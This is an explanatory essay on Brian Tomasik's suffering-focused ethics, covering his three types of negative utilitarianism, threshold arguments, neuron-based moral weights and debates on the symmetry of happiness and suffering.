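# Brian Tomasik's suffering-focused ethics and his three types of negative utilitarianism

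## What does Brian Tomasik value, and how did he come to it?

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist and researcher who writes about ethics, animals and the far future. His central claim is that preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, matters far more than creating happiness. He has published essays on his own website since 2006, at first under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst, which he also used in *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), an interview with the blog Hoover Hog. He studied computer science, worked on search ranking at Microsoft, and left in 2013 to co-found the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which studies how to reduce suffering.

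Tomasik's views descend from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for the wellbeing of everyone it affects, counting each person's wellbeing equally. A town council reasons this way if it chooses where to put a bus stop by adding up everybody's walking time and giving the mayor's no extra weight. Under classical utilitarianism, the right act is the one that maximises total happiness minus total suffering. Suppose a street party gives its guests 100 units of enjoyment and causes the sleepless neighbours 30 units of misery. A classical utilitarian would hold the party because it produces a net gain of 70 units.

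Negative utilitarianism (NU), in Tomasik's basic definition, treats suffering as bad and happiness as neutral, and aims to minimise total suffering. Under NU, only the neighbours' 30 units of suffering count, so the party should not go ahead unless it relieves more than 30 units of loneliness among the guests. Negative-leaning utilitarianism (NLU) counts happiness but gives suffering far more weight. If suffering weighs ten times as much, the neighbours' suffering comes to 300, which outweighs the guests' 100 units of happiness, so the party should not go ahead. If it weighs three times as much, the neighbours' suffering comes to 90, and the party should go ahead.

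Suffering-focused ethics includes any moral view that gives special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not the view is utilitarian. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) say that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees, and they include views that also recognize duties, rights or virtues. For example, a doctor who always treats the worst pain first but would never lie to a patient, however comforting the lie, has a suffering-focused view that isn't utilitarian.

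Tomasik often uses two technical terms. One thing has lexical priority over another when even the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of the other. For a shopper with a severe nut allergy, safety has lexical priority over price, so no discount makes up for nuts, and price matters only when choosing between nut-free products. A person-moment is a person at a single moment, whose preferences may conflict with those of the same person at other times. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) gives the example of someone who crosses hot sand barefoot to swim in the sea. The person-moment on the sand has burning feet, and a later one enjoys the swim. Tomasik needs this concept for his proposal that consent marks the point where happiness can no longer make up for suffering.

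### The change of 2006

Tomasik's account of his development, in Essays on Reducing Suffering, begins in 2003, when an English teacher assigned his class a 500-word journal entry every week, usually on a philosophical topic. He kept writing after the course ended, and by June 2006, aged 19, he had a long collection of essays. That month he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose *Hedonistic Imperative* calls for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce replied, asking how he could encourage Tomasik to get a website, and soon reserved a domain name for him.

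Until then Tomasik had been, he recalls, "a very ordinary utilitarian" along the lines of Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher known for his utilitarian arguments about animals and global poverty. He thought happiness was pretty important and that creating new happiness, even in organisms that did not yet exist, was a moral priority. Then, during 2006, he spent time thinking about how awful suffering is. Pearce's writings on suffering resonated with him, and he met another friend who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. Tomasik came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture.

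Tomasik reports that suffering came to weigh more with him, not that an argument showed his old view to be false. His later writing fits this account. In an essay from 2022 or after, *Is my suffering focus a bias*, he calls the feeling that extreme suffering is horrible beyond comparison his "moral bedrock", and says he would sooner abandon almost any other moral intuition. His best guess at the cause is that he feels abnormally high anxiety when he imagines extreme pain, and that a painful inflammation of the esophagus in his teens plausibly contributed. (He does not mind mild pain much, and thinks he feels pleasure about as strongly as other people do.) This is introspection many years after the event, so it is weak evidence about what caused his view, but it shows what sort of support he thinks the view has.

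In 2008, on a friend's recommendation, Tomasik changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he thought the new title would be more persuasive because many people treat "utilitarianism" as a dirty word, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering. When he moved the site to a new domain in 2014, he added that he worried naive utilitarianism can make people more Machiavellian.

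### A parliament of values

Tomasik has put numbers on these values in "Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions", on Reducing Suffering, using a device from the literature on moral uncertainty called the moral parliament. Each moral view that a person takes seriously is treated as a party with seats in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the parties decide what to do. Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth to be uncertain about, so he uses the parliament to represent incompatible values that he holds at the same time. Seats can also stand for shares of his time, money and social capital.

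Judging by his choices, a significant portion of the parliament is selfish. He gives 90% of the altruistic remainder to negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering and 10% to a mix of other goods: happiness, love, friendship, knowledge, accomplishment, diversity, and even paperclips, a stock example of a goal that humans find pointless. Anything that some agent cares about qualifies for this second group.

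The 90% is a share of influence, not an exchange rate in which suffering weighs nine times as much as happiness. Happiness has no weight inside the 90% bloc. An altruist who split a $1,000 donation this way would give $900 to preventing extreme suffering and $100 to everything else.

A second split concerns which kind of suffering matters. Tomasik gives 70% to hedonic experience (how a life feels from the inside) and 30% to preference frustration (not getting what one wants). The two usually go together, but if a man's children ignore his dying wish about his garden, they frustrate a preference without causing him pain. Tomasik defines suffering by the motivation to end one's current mental state, so a patient with pain asymbolia, who feels pain without being bothered by it, does not suffer.

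Tomasik warns that most of his numbers are "just quick intuitive guesses" with no real method behind them. He published the table in 2015 and has revised it since. Pablo Stafforini copied the original beside his own answers in *My beliefs*, so readers can compare the two versions. Tomasik's credence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics fell from 70% to 40%, but the 90/10 and 70/30 splits did not change. This may be because his values are settled, or only because people are less inclined to adjust round numbers.

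Within the 90% bloc, Tomasik leans towards a threshold view. He thinks small everyday pains don't really matter, while extreme ones, such as those of a conscious animal being disembowelled by a predator, are so bad that no amount of pleasure can outweigh them. Some extreme pains can still be worse than others. This view is lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism (NU), one of three types of NU he distinguishes. He does not know what he would say about "torture versus dust specks", the standard puzzle of whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people, but he thinks the answer matters less in practice.

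In his later essay, Tomasik is less firm about both extreme and mild suffering. He is unsure whether no amount of happiness could outweigh burning alive, or whether it would take billions of years of happiness to outweigh one minute of it. He also now gives mild pains some weight, since he balances them against pleasures. He might say that about 100 people enjoying a mild pleasure can outweigh one person in mild pain. An extra week of joyful honeymoon for a couple seems to him worth a stubbed toe that hurts for fifteen seconds, though he doesn't feel strongly about the case.

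### Rats, fruit flies and the 2/5 power

Tomasik cares about any animal that can suffer, so he needs a way to compare the suffering of a human with that of a fly. He treats the badness of an animal's suffering as roughly proportional to N^(2/5), where N is its number of neurons, assuming the animals being compared suffer at similar intensity relative to what each can feel. An animal with ten times as many neurons therefore gets only about two and a half times the moral weight.

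He concludes that a human's suffering is about 11 times as bad as a rat's and about 240 times as bad as a fruit fly's. These figures correspond to neuron counts of roughly 86 billion for a human, 200 million for a rat and 100,000 for a fruit fly. A human therefore has 430 times as many neurons as a rat and 860,000 times as many as a fruit fly, and raising those ratios to the power 2/5 gives about 11 and 240.

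The rule can seem to favour humans, but Tomasik replies that it is probably much easier to spare 11 rats or 240 fruit flies from terrible suffering than to spare one human. He notes that people in some buildings kill dozens of rats and hundreds of flies in a single summer.

But the exponent will not sit still. Tomasik says his intuitions about it change a lot, and that he sometimes uses 1/2, 2/3 or plain N. With the same neuron counts, one human's suffering then equals that of this many animals:

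| Exponent | Rats | Fruit flies |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 11 | 240 |
| 1/2 | 21 | 930 |
| 2/3 | 57 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 430 | 860,000 |

The choice of exponent changes the answer by a factor of about 40 for rats and more than 3,000 for flies, enough to determine whether insects account for most of the world's suffering or very little of it. One reason for a higher exponent, which Tomasik credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is to stop tiny invertebrates from outweighing all other animals in the calculation. That means choosing the formula partly by whether its results are tolerable. Tomasik is open about this. He got the 2/5 from "a crude interpolation" of how much he cares about different animals, so only the N comes from neuroscience.

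### No moral facts

Tomasik gives 98% credence (96% in 2015) to moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what agents care about. On this view, a classical utilitarian who would accept some torture for enough bliss cares about different things than Tomasik does, but has not made a factual error. Tomasik describes moral views, including his own, as biases that people choose to keep. He tells readers who feel pushed into valuing vast future happiness that their values can be whatever they want them to be.

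An anti-realist can care about happiness and suffering equally, or about neither, so anti-realism does not lead to a focus on suffering. But it does limit what Tomasik can argue. He can point out facts, or show people that two of their intuitions conflict, but he cannot claim that anyone who still disagrees has missed something. Stafforini, by contrast, holds that pleasant experiences are objectively valuable whether or not anyone wants them. He put only 20% credence in anti-realism and 1% in Tomasik's form of negative utilitarianism. He saw no reason to treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically, and said he trusted his own judgement when comparing their intensities. He can therefore say that Tomasik is probably wrong about an objective matter, which is a stronger criticism than Tomasik's anti-realism allows him to make in return.

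### Space, compromise and changing minds

The most consequential entry in Tomasik's table is his 72% credence that human-inspired colonisation of space, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, had already put the figure at about 70%. He argued that settlers could spread wild animals to other planets, and that advanced civilisations could run simulations full of sentient creatures or rely on computer programs similar enough to our own pain processes to count as suffering. Colonisation could also reduce suffering, and Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the misery of alien wildlife. Tomasik answers that nobody has found any aliens, that most alien life may not be sentient, and that environmentalists would want to leave it alone. His strongest reply is that life on planets captures a tiny fraction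 of a star's energy, so a civilisation that harvested the rest could run vastly more minds than biology does now. Total suffering would then rise unless suffering among those minds were exceedingly rare.

Tomasik uses a toy case to consider whether human colonisation of space would reduce suffering if aliens might otherwise colonise it. He supposes that colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonisation guided by humane values half a unit, with an even chance that humans lose control of the process to something no kinder than the aliens. The expected suffering from human colonisation is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. Going first therefore reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive is above 75%, which he finds hard to believe. He more or less admits that the inputs are invented, and he cites this sort of calculation as a main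 reason for staying uncertain.

The 72% is Tomasik's probability that colonisation would lead to more suffering than there was before it, not that the future will hold more suffering than happiness. Stafforini first took it to mean more suffering than happiness and answered 1%. On the other reading he answered 99%, which makes him more confident than Tomasik. Tomasik's table now includes a note that defines the term. Tomasik finds it plausible that colonisation would produce ten or even a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. A classical utilitarian could accept every one of his forecasts and still welcome colonisation, so the disagreement is about values.

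Despite his focus on reducing suffering, Tomasik advises against campaigning to stop space travel. He argues that others will keep developing the technology and end up with most of the power, so opponents have only a tiny chance of stopping colonisation and are likely to make themselves hated. He would prefer a deal in which suffering reducers let others pursue their plans in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering. Shulman pressed him to consider cooperating with other value systems, and Tomasik says he resisted at first but then decided Shulman was right.

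The other part of his strategy is to change what people care about. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) gave two reasons to prioritize this over human survival: fewer people are working on it, and values seem easier to shift than the odds of extinction. He made the case on behalf of people who want to fill space with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much wellbeing as possible, but the same reasons apply to suffering-focused values, and his site includes an essay called "Reasons to Promote Suffering-Focused Ethics". He concedes that support for utilitronium may depend mostly on factors outside anyone's control. And if values are as malleable as he thinks, a later campaign can reverse the change, so people who spread values also need some reason to expect the change to last.

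## What are the three types of negative utilitarianism, and does it matter which is right?

Tomasik leans towards a threshold in his table of beliefs, but he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. In *Am I NLU or NU?*, a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, Tomasik (2013) recalled that he used to think of himself as negative-leaning, meaning he thought enough happiness could outweigh any suffering. On reflection, he found that he would not accept a day in hell for any number of days in heaven. After a reader pointed out a major flaw in the post, he rewrote it as an essay, "Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism".

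### Three intuitions that cannot all be true

In that essay, Tomasik (2013) sets out three claims that he finds intuitive:

- **Small pains:** happiness can outweigh small pains. He would accept mild nausea in exchange for extra days with a good friend.
- **Finitude:** no pain is infinitely worse than any other pain.
- **Hell:** no amount of happiness could outweigh a day in hell. By hell he means something like drowning in lava for a whole day with his capacity for pain intact. He would rather not exist, since he wouldn't be around to miss heaven.

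He also assumes total utilitarianism, so the value of an outcome is the sum of everything good and bad in it. He treats this sum as linear, so ten identical moments of pain are ten times as bad as one. He also assumes that the ranking of outcomes is complete, meaning that any two can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B, then A is also worse than everything that B is worse than.

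Given these assumptions, the three intuitions contradict each other. Let h be the value of a happy day, p the badness of a bout of nausea, and H the badness of a day in hell. By the small-pains intuition, some number k of happy days outweighs one bout of nausea, so kh > p. By finitude, a day in hell is as bad as some finite number M of bouts of nausea, so H = Mp. Multiplying the first inequality by M gives kMh > Mp = H, so kM happy days outweigh the day in hell. If two happy days outweigh the nausea and a day in hell is a billion times worse than nausea, then two billion happy days, or about 5.5 million years, outweigh a day in hell. A larger M increases the number of happy days needed, but the number is always finite.

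Two of the three types of negative utilitarianism (NU) block the derivation. In plain NU, happiness has no value, so h is zero and no k exists. In lexical-threshold NU, no M exists, because suffering above the threshold is infinitely worse than suffering below it. (Tomasik suggests representing such values with hyperreal numbers, which add infinite quantities to the ordinary numbers.) Negative-leaning utilitarianism (NLU) accepts the derivation and so must reject the hell intuition, though it might still take millions of years of happy life to outweigh one minute inside a brazen bull, a hollow metal bull for roasting people alive.

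### Ord's four types

Less than a month before Tomasik's post, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, had divided the family into four. Three of his types roughly match Tomasik's:

| Tomasik's type | Rejected intuition | What makes up for a day in hell? | Ord's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| NU | Small pains | Nothing | Absolute NU |
| Lexical-threshold NU | Finitude | Nothing, though happiness can make up for milder pains | Lexical threshold NU |
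| NLU | Hell | A vast but finite amount of happiness | Weak NU |

Ord's extra type is lexical NU, in which happiness counts but only breaks ties, because no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. He imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to decline into a world whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian wouldn't care whether this happened, while a lexical one would save the utopia unless sacrificing it would spare one inhabitant a pricked thumb. Both reject the small-pains intuition, which may be why Tomasik doesn't list lexical NU separately.

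Ord and Tomasik also define the threshold type slightly differently. Ord's threshold is an *amount* of suffering that no happiness can outweigh, so a great many headaches might add up to it. Tomasik's is an *intensity* that one individual feels, and suffering above it is worse than any number of headaches. Some objections work against only one of these definitions.

### From 1000°C down to 50°C

Tomasik uses a sequence of burns to test whether extreme suffering is only finitely worse than milder suffering. It starts with 1 day at 1000°C, then 10 days at 999°C, and each further step is one degree cooler and ten times longer. By 987°C, the burning lasts longer than the universe has existed. The sequence ends with 10^950 days at 50°C, which is still uncomfortably hot. Each step seems to him worse overall than the one before. If that is right, then by transitivity the last step is worse than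 the day at 1000°C, and there is no infinite gap between them. He is unsure because a brain might switch to fundamentally different dynamics somewhere along the way, and the suffering on the hotter side of the switch might be lexically worse.

In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Magnus Vinding (2020) objects that temperature doesn't measure suffering. Someone kept at 50°C for long enough would eventually feel far worse than "uncomfortably hot", so the supposedly mild end of the sequence may contain extreme suffering. Touching something at 200°C for a split second, on the other hand, may not hurt at all. This is a fair criticism of the example, but critics of thresholds can avoid it by describing the sequence using the felt intensity of pain instead of temperature.

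In a later revision of the essay, Tomasik considers whether the sequence argument commits the continuum fallacy, which is to infer that two states aren't distinct because a series of small steps connects them. Some men are bald even though losing a single hair never makes a man bald. In the same way, unbearable pain and barely noticeable pain are distinct whatever lies between them. But that distinction isn't enough to defend the threshold, because the sequence argument requires only that each step make things worse, not that the two ends be alike. Tomasik accepts that whether unbearable pain is lexically worse or just much worse remains an open moral question.

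He then asks whether "unbearable" could have a precise threshold. Suppose a person will get a large reward for spending a minute in water at some temperature, but can press a button at any moment to stop the pain and forfeit the reward. The person would presumably last the minute at 40°C, but almost anybody would press the button at 150°C. If someone ran an exact simulation of the person at every whole degree in between (which Tomasik says would be extremely unethical), each run would show definitively whether the person presses the button. There might not even be a single threshold, since the person might press it at 55, 57 and 58 degrees and at everything above 60, but not at 56 or 59.

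As Tomasik notes, the results would change with the reward, the duration, the person and the person's mood. The reward is the most awkward of these for a defender of thresholds. A bigger prize would presumably keep some people in hotter water, so the test finds the temperature at which *that* prize stops being enough, whereas a lexical threshold requires a point at which no prize would be. (His later proposal about consent is an attempt to fix that point.)

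Vagueness can also count against the threshold. Tomasik suggests that if "unbearable" has no sharp boundary, then perhaps even a speck of dust in the eye is unbearable to some minuscule degree, and enough specks would outweigh fifty years of torture. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of lexical priority has to explain why some person's threshold is 81.3°C and not 81.2°C. Tomasik guesses that the defender would "just have to pick something".

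### Torture, dust specks and transitivity

Giving up the small-pains intuition doesn't solve the puzzle of torture versus dust specks, because nobody in the puzzle gains any happiness. Finitude implies that torture is only finitely many times worse than a speck, so enough specks must be worse than the torture. Tomasik concludes that the problem probably lies with finitude or hell instead.

Those two intuitions are logically compatible, because someone who thinks happiness is worthless can hold both. The broader feeling behind the hell intuition, that *nothing* compares with suffering of that kind, does conflict with finitude. Plain NU is therefore consistent, but anyone who adopts it because of that feeling will find that it still counts enough dust specks as worse than the torture.

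The philosopher Larry Temkin avoids the conclusion of such sequences by rejecting transitivity, so that each step can be worse than the last without the final item being worse than the first. Tomasik calls this "too absurd to consider as a possibility". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, gives a standard reason for agreeing with Tomasik. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original item and three pennies fewer.

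Tomasik does not choose among the three types. The desire for happy moments seems weak to him when he imagines never having existed, so he is tempted to drop the small-pains intuition. The heat sequence supports finitude, but possible switches in brain dynamics count against it. He knows that critics will blame the hell intuition on scope neglect, the human failure to feel the difference between large numbers, but the intuition persists however long he thinks about it. He regards his brain as a jumble of impulses, so he isn't surprised that his intuitions conflict.

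### The case against a threshold

Bentham's Bulldog puts the sequence objection in terms of felt pain, which avoids the problem with thermometers. Take one torture, make it imperceptibly less intense, and inflict it on 100,000 times as many people. Surely that is worse. Repeat until the pain is no worse than a dust speck, and by transitivity the specks are worse than the torture. A defender of thresholds has to say that at least one of these steps does not make things worse. (Ord makes a similar complaint about discontinuity.)

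*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* makes the same objection with cases close to the threshold. If the threshold is one of intensity, it is better for a billion people, or any larger number, to suffer just below it than for one person to suffer just above it. If suffering can instead add up across people to reach the threshold, as Ord's wording allows, then once the total is just short of it, preventing a little more pain, about as bad as stepping on a Lego brick, matters more than any amount of joy.

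Aaron Bergman, whose defence of lexical views prompted the essay, replied in a comment that the dispute is over what counts as more suffering. He also denied that the state just below the threshold feels almost the same as the state just above it. He compared this to starting at 1 and subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27, and so on. The number falls at every step but never gets below 1/2. Suffering might likewise become milder at every step without ever becoming bearable. But the analogy only works if the steps shrink. Cooling the water one degree at a time gets from 1000°C to 50°C in 950 steps, so if there is a jump, it happens at one of those steps. Bergman therefore needs a small physical change to make an enormous difference to how the pain feels. That is possible, and it is close to Tomasik's suggestion about brain dynamics, but it is a claim about brains that needs evidence.

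Bentham's Bulldog also borrows an argument about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe seems better than a one-in-N chance of preventing one torture, where N is enormous. Suppose that N distant galaxies each face this choice. If preventing the toe stubs is better in each galaxy, it seems better in all of them together. Yet the alternative would have prevented about one torture, so a large enough number of stubbed toes is worse than a torture. A defender of thresholds can reply that even the tiniest risk of torture is worse than everyone on Earth stubbing a toe, or that what happens in one galaxy affects which choice is better in another, but both replies are uncomfortable.

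### Mogensen's route to a threshold

There is also an argument for thresholds that starts from premises many people accept. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) considers whole lives instead of moments. He assumes that any two populations can be compared, that the ranking is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. He then adds the premise that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. His other premise is that however many good lives we add to the world, also adding enough of those slightly bad lives would make the world worse than if we had added neither.

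Suppose ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Then even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than k slightly bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times k slightly bad lives, which contradicts the premise. For any number of good lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives. So no number of good lives can make up for one tortured life.

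This argument won't convert anyone who accepts finitude, because its premise about tortured lives already denies finitude for lives. But it does link comparisons between kinds of suffering to comparisons between suffering and happiness. Someone who thinks torture is worse than any number of dust specks, and has never considered whether bliss could make up for torture, may be closer to Tomasik's view than they realise.

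Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable. One way to avoid the conclusion is to accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another is to hold that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of slightly bad ones. Allowing some populations to be incomparable helps little, because even then nothing can make up for a large enough number of tortured lives.

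### Can a threshold do without a jump?

*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to argue that lexical priority does not require a single jump between one level of suffering and the next. On one such view, enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, and enough separate seconds of torment are worse than three continuous seconds, but no number of stubbed toes is worse than three continuous seconds.

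The result is sound, but Tomasik's assumptions rule it out. If n stubbed toes are at least as bad as one second of torment, and badness adds up linearly, then 3n stubbed toes are at least as bad as three seconds of torment, as in the first stage of Mogensen's proof. So Vinding's way of avoiding the jump requires giving up linear addition, at least between different intensities of pain. Vinding accepts this in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (2022), and questions whether real numbers and ordinary addition suit suffering at all. He prefers a proposal based on one by Simon Knutsson, in which one pain can be lexically worse than another to a degree. If each small step counts for a degree of 0.01, a hundred steps could take the degree from 0 to 1 without any sharp break.

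Vinding's reply to the charge of scope neglect is stronger. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, and infers that nobody should trust their intuitions about vast numbers of dust specks. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, answers that people in comfort also fail to grasp how bad extreme suffering is, which he calls "intensity neglect". He adds that studies of scope neglect vary the number of victims of the *same* harm, so they don't test comparisons between very different harms. The two biases favor opposite conclusions and their sizes are unknown, which weakens the case against the hell intuition but doesn't make the intuition reliable.

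Vinding also separates thought experiments from real decisions. In practice, a vast number of apparently mild pains would probably include a few agonising ones. A believer in lexical priority could therefore choose to prevent all those stubbed toes for the sake of those few.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

Tomasik thinks it hardly matters which type is right. By his estimate, a traditional utilitarian would put the future's ratio of happiness to suffering between 1:1 and 10:1, and certainly no higher than 1000:1. Even as a negative-leaning utilitarian, he would require a ratio above 1,000,000:1 for the happiness to outweigh the suffering.

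In the most favourable case, the future contains 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores this future at 1,000 − 1 = +999. With Tomasik's weight, NLU gives 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000, and plain NU gives −1. If any of the suffering is extreme, the threshold view holds that no amount of happiness can make up for it, so all three types of NU count this future as bad.

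This agreement depends largely on the million-to-one weight. A negative-leaning utilitarian who weighted suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness would score the same future at 1,000 − 100 = +900 and welcome it. So Tomasik has shown only that his own version of NLU agrees with the other two types. He also gives no calculation for his ceiling on the ratio of happiness to suffering. In a future with ten million units of happiness and one of suffering, even his weight gives 10,000,000 − 1,000,000 = +9,000,000, while plain NU still gives −1.

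The types can also disagree about whether a great many mild pains are worse than a little extreme suffering. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, quotes a case by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. In outcome A, everyone gets a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, plain NU favours B when there are more than a trillion people. The threshold view favours A, because no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. NLU also favours A, even with the million-to-one weight. A century has about three billion seconds, so if one second of bliss is as good as a pinprick is bad, the bliss still outweighs the pinprick by about 3,000 to 1. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the case does not count against every version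 of NU.

Nobody will face that choice, but trades between mild and extreme suffering are more common. Suppose a charity can prevent either one hour of agony or ten billion mild headaches, and that the agony is a million times as bad as a headache. Plain NU favours preventing the headaches by 10,000 to 1, while the threshold view favours preventing the agony. With only 100,000 headaches, both favour preventing the agony. Tomasik answers that extreme suffering isn't astronomically rarer than mild suffering, so a plain negative utilitarian might still prioritize it. That may hold for the world as a whole, but a charity that can relieve a lot of mild pain cheaply would still have to decide whether to accept a threshold.

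## Why does Tomasik think happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering?

All three types of negative utilitarianism give suffering more weight than happiness. Tomasik believes that no amount of happiness can "cancel out" extreme torture, and in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) he distinguishes two things this could mean. The first is that extreme suffering is by its nature more intense than any happiness could be. The second is that preventing extreme suffering would matter more even if some happiness were just as intense.

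Tomasik argues that suffering takes moral priority over happiness, but he argues against the claim that suffering is always stronger. That claim would make his position easier to defend, because even a classical utilitarian would usually put suffering first if it were always stronger. Without it, he needs a moral reason to treat equally strong experiences differently.

### How far pleasure mirrors pain

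Tomasik accepts that in animals that evolved, the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures. He says most people can't think of any emotional event for which they would endure torture of the same length. His explanation, which he takes from Carl Shulman, is that an animal can lose all its future offspring in one moment by dying, while the best single event gives it only some chance of one pregnancy, or a rise in status that may help it find mates. Suppose an animal can expect six more offspring. It loses all six if it is fatally wounded, but a mating with a one-in-three chance of success adds only a third of an offspring on average. If the strength of feelings matches the size of these gains and losses, the worst pain will be far stronger than the best pleasure.

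This explanation doesn't apply to a mind that somebody designs, such as a digital one. To see whether such a mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst pains, Tomasik compares the components of the two experiences, including these:

| Component | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The brain judges the situation painful | The brain judges the situation pleasant |
| Learning | Less inclination to repeat the action | More inclination to repeat the action |
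| Memory | Strong traumatic memories | Strong joyful memories |
| Behaviour | Trying to escape | Trying to continue |
| Planning | Working out how to make it stop | Working out how to make it last |
| Hormones | Stress hormones | Different hormones, not the same ones in reverse |

Most of these features have a counterpart in pleasure. Tomasik also cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed that pleasure and pain both narrow attention, affect learning and push other goals aside. The hormonal effects are less clearly opposite, but Tomasik doubts that bodily changes account for most of what makes suffering bad. It is less clear whether the urge to escape pain and the urge to continue pleasure are opposites or two different kinds of impulse. He presents this as a dialogue between a defender and a critic of symmetry, and neither side clearly wins.

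The defender's best example is a simple reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns which actions earn it higher numerical rewards. Suppose its rewards run from 0 to 1 and we call 0.5 neutral. A reward of 0.3 is then a pain of 0.2, and a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure of 0.2. For an agent that doesn't discount the future, this pair is worth the same as two neutral rewards, because 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.5 + 0.5, so the pleasure exactly offsets the pain.

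But the neutral point is arbitrary. If we call 1 neutral instead, rewards of 0.3 and 0.7 become pains of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent makes the same choices. As long as it always has the same number of experiences, its choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so we can't use them to determine where suffering begins. For more human-like minds, Tomasik suggests on his website, Reducing Suffering, that we compare rewards with familiar experiences. If a reward affects the brain as eating chocolate does, only more strongly, we can call it a stronger pleasure.

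Tomasik is wary of relying on what a mind says about its experience, since any computer can print the sentence "This experience is worth being tortured for." Still, he finds it plausible that some possible mind could say this and be accurately describing its internal state. He therefore grants that happiness and suffering are roughly symmetric in principle.

Simon Knutsson thinks comparing amounts of pleasure and pain may not even make sense. Shulman argued that hardware built for the purpose could produce as much pleasure per joule of energy as pain. Knutsson (2017) replied that nobody can say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce without first defining a unit of each, and that pleasure and pain raise the same problem. He added that equal energy efficiency wouldn't imply equal intensity, because a machine could produce as much total pleasure as pain by spreading the pleasure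 over many mild experiences. These doubts are a bigger problem for classical utilitarianism, which has to subtract suffering from happiness, than for Tomasik, who grants for the sake of argument that pleasure and pain could be equally strong and argues that this wouldn't settle the moral question.

### One tortured mind and two blissful ones

In his main thought experiment, Tomasik imagines an empty room with a button. Pressing it creates three person-like minds, one tortured and two blissful, with the bliss roughly as strong as the torture. Whoever presses it can do nothing afterwards to help the tortured mind. A classical utilitarian would press the button because it creates two units of happiness and only one of suffering. Tomasik finds it obvious that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree.

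Refusing to press the button doesn't prove Tomasik's claim that happiness can't make up for torture. If each blissful mind is worth 1 and the torture counts for −w, pressing produces 2 − w, so anyone who gives the torture a weight above 2 will refuse. Someone with a weight of 3 would refuse two blissful minds but accept four. With the million-to-one weight that Tomasik considers elsewhere, more than a million blissful minds would be enough. Only someone who would refuse any number of blissful minds thinks that happiness can't make up for torture. Refusing therefore supports negative-leaning utilitarianism at least as well as it supports a threshold, and Tomasik's stronger conclusion still depends on his hell intuition.

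In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus suggests a better test, which is to ask people how many inhabitants a utopia would need before they would create it along with 100 people in extreme suffering. Some might answer "infinite". He warns that the answers will depend on the wording and on the kind of suffering. For example, one person might demand many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for a single good hour.

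Tomasik considers other reasons people might refuse, such as being unable to imagine bliss as strong as torture. He suggests comparing milder experiences, such as one person's fear during an interrogation and two people's joy as they kiss after a long separation. He expects many people would still refuse. But he admits that the fear is probably more intense per second than the joy, so his example doesn't remove the difficulty.

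People may also be reluctant to press the button because it seems unfair for one mind to suffer for the happiness of two others. Tomasik suspects that more people would press it if it created a single person who alternated between one hour of torture and two hours of bliss. If he is right, part of that reluctance is about fairness rather than the weight of suffering. He replies that the later bliss doesn't compensate the person-moment being tortured, who would rather not exist. The question then becomes whose judgement of the suffering should count.

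People may also refuse because pressing the button makes them responsible for the torture. Tomasik thinks fewer people might choose nonexistence if the three minds already existed and the button would make them vanish. He answers that most future suffering will probably come from people actively spreading computing power through the galaxy, so the original version is closer to the choice we face. Even if he is right, that doesn't show whether people refuse because they think suffering outweighs happiness or because they don't want to be responsible for it.

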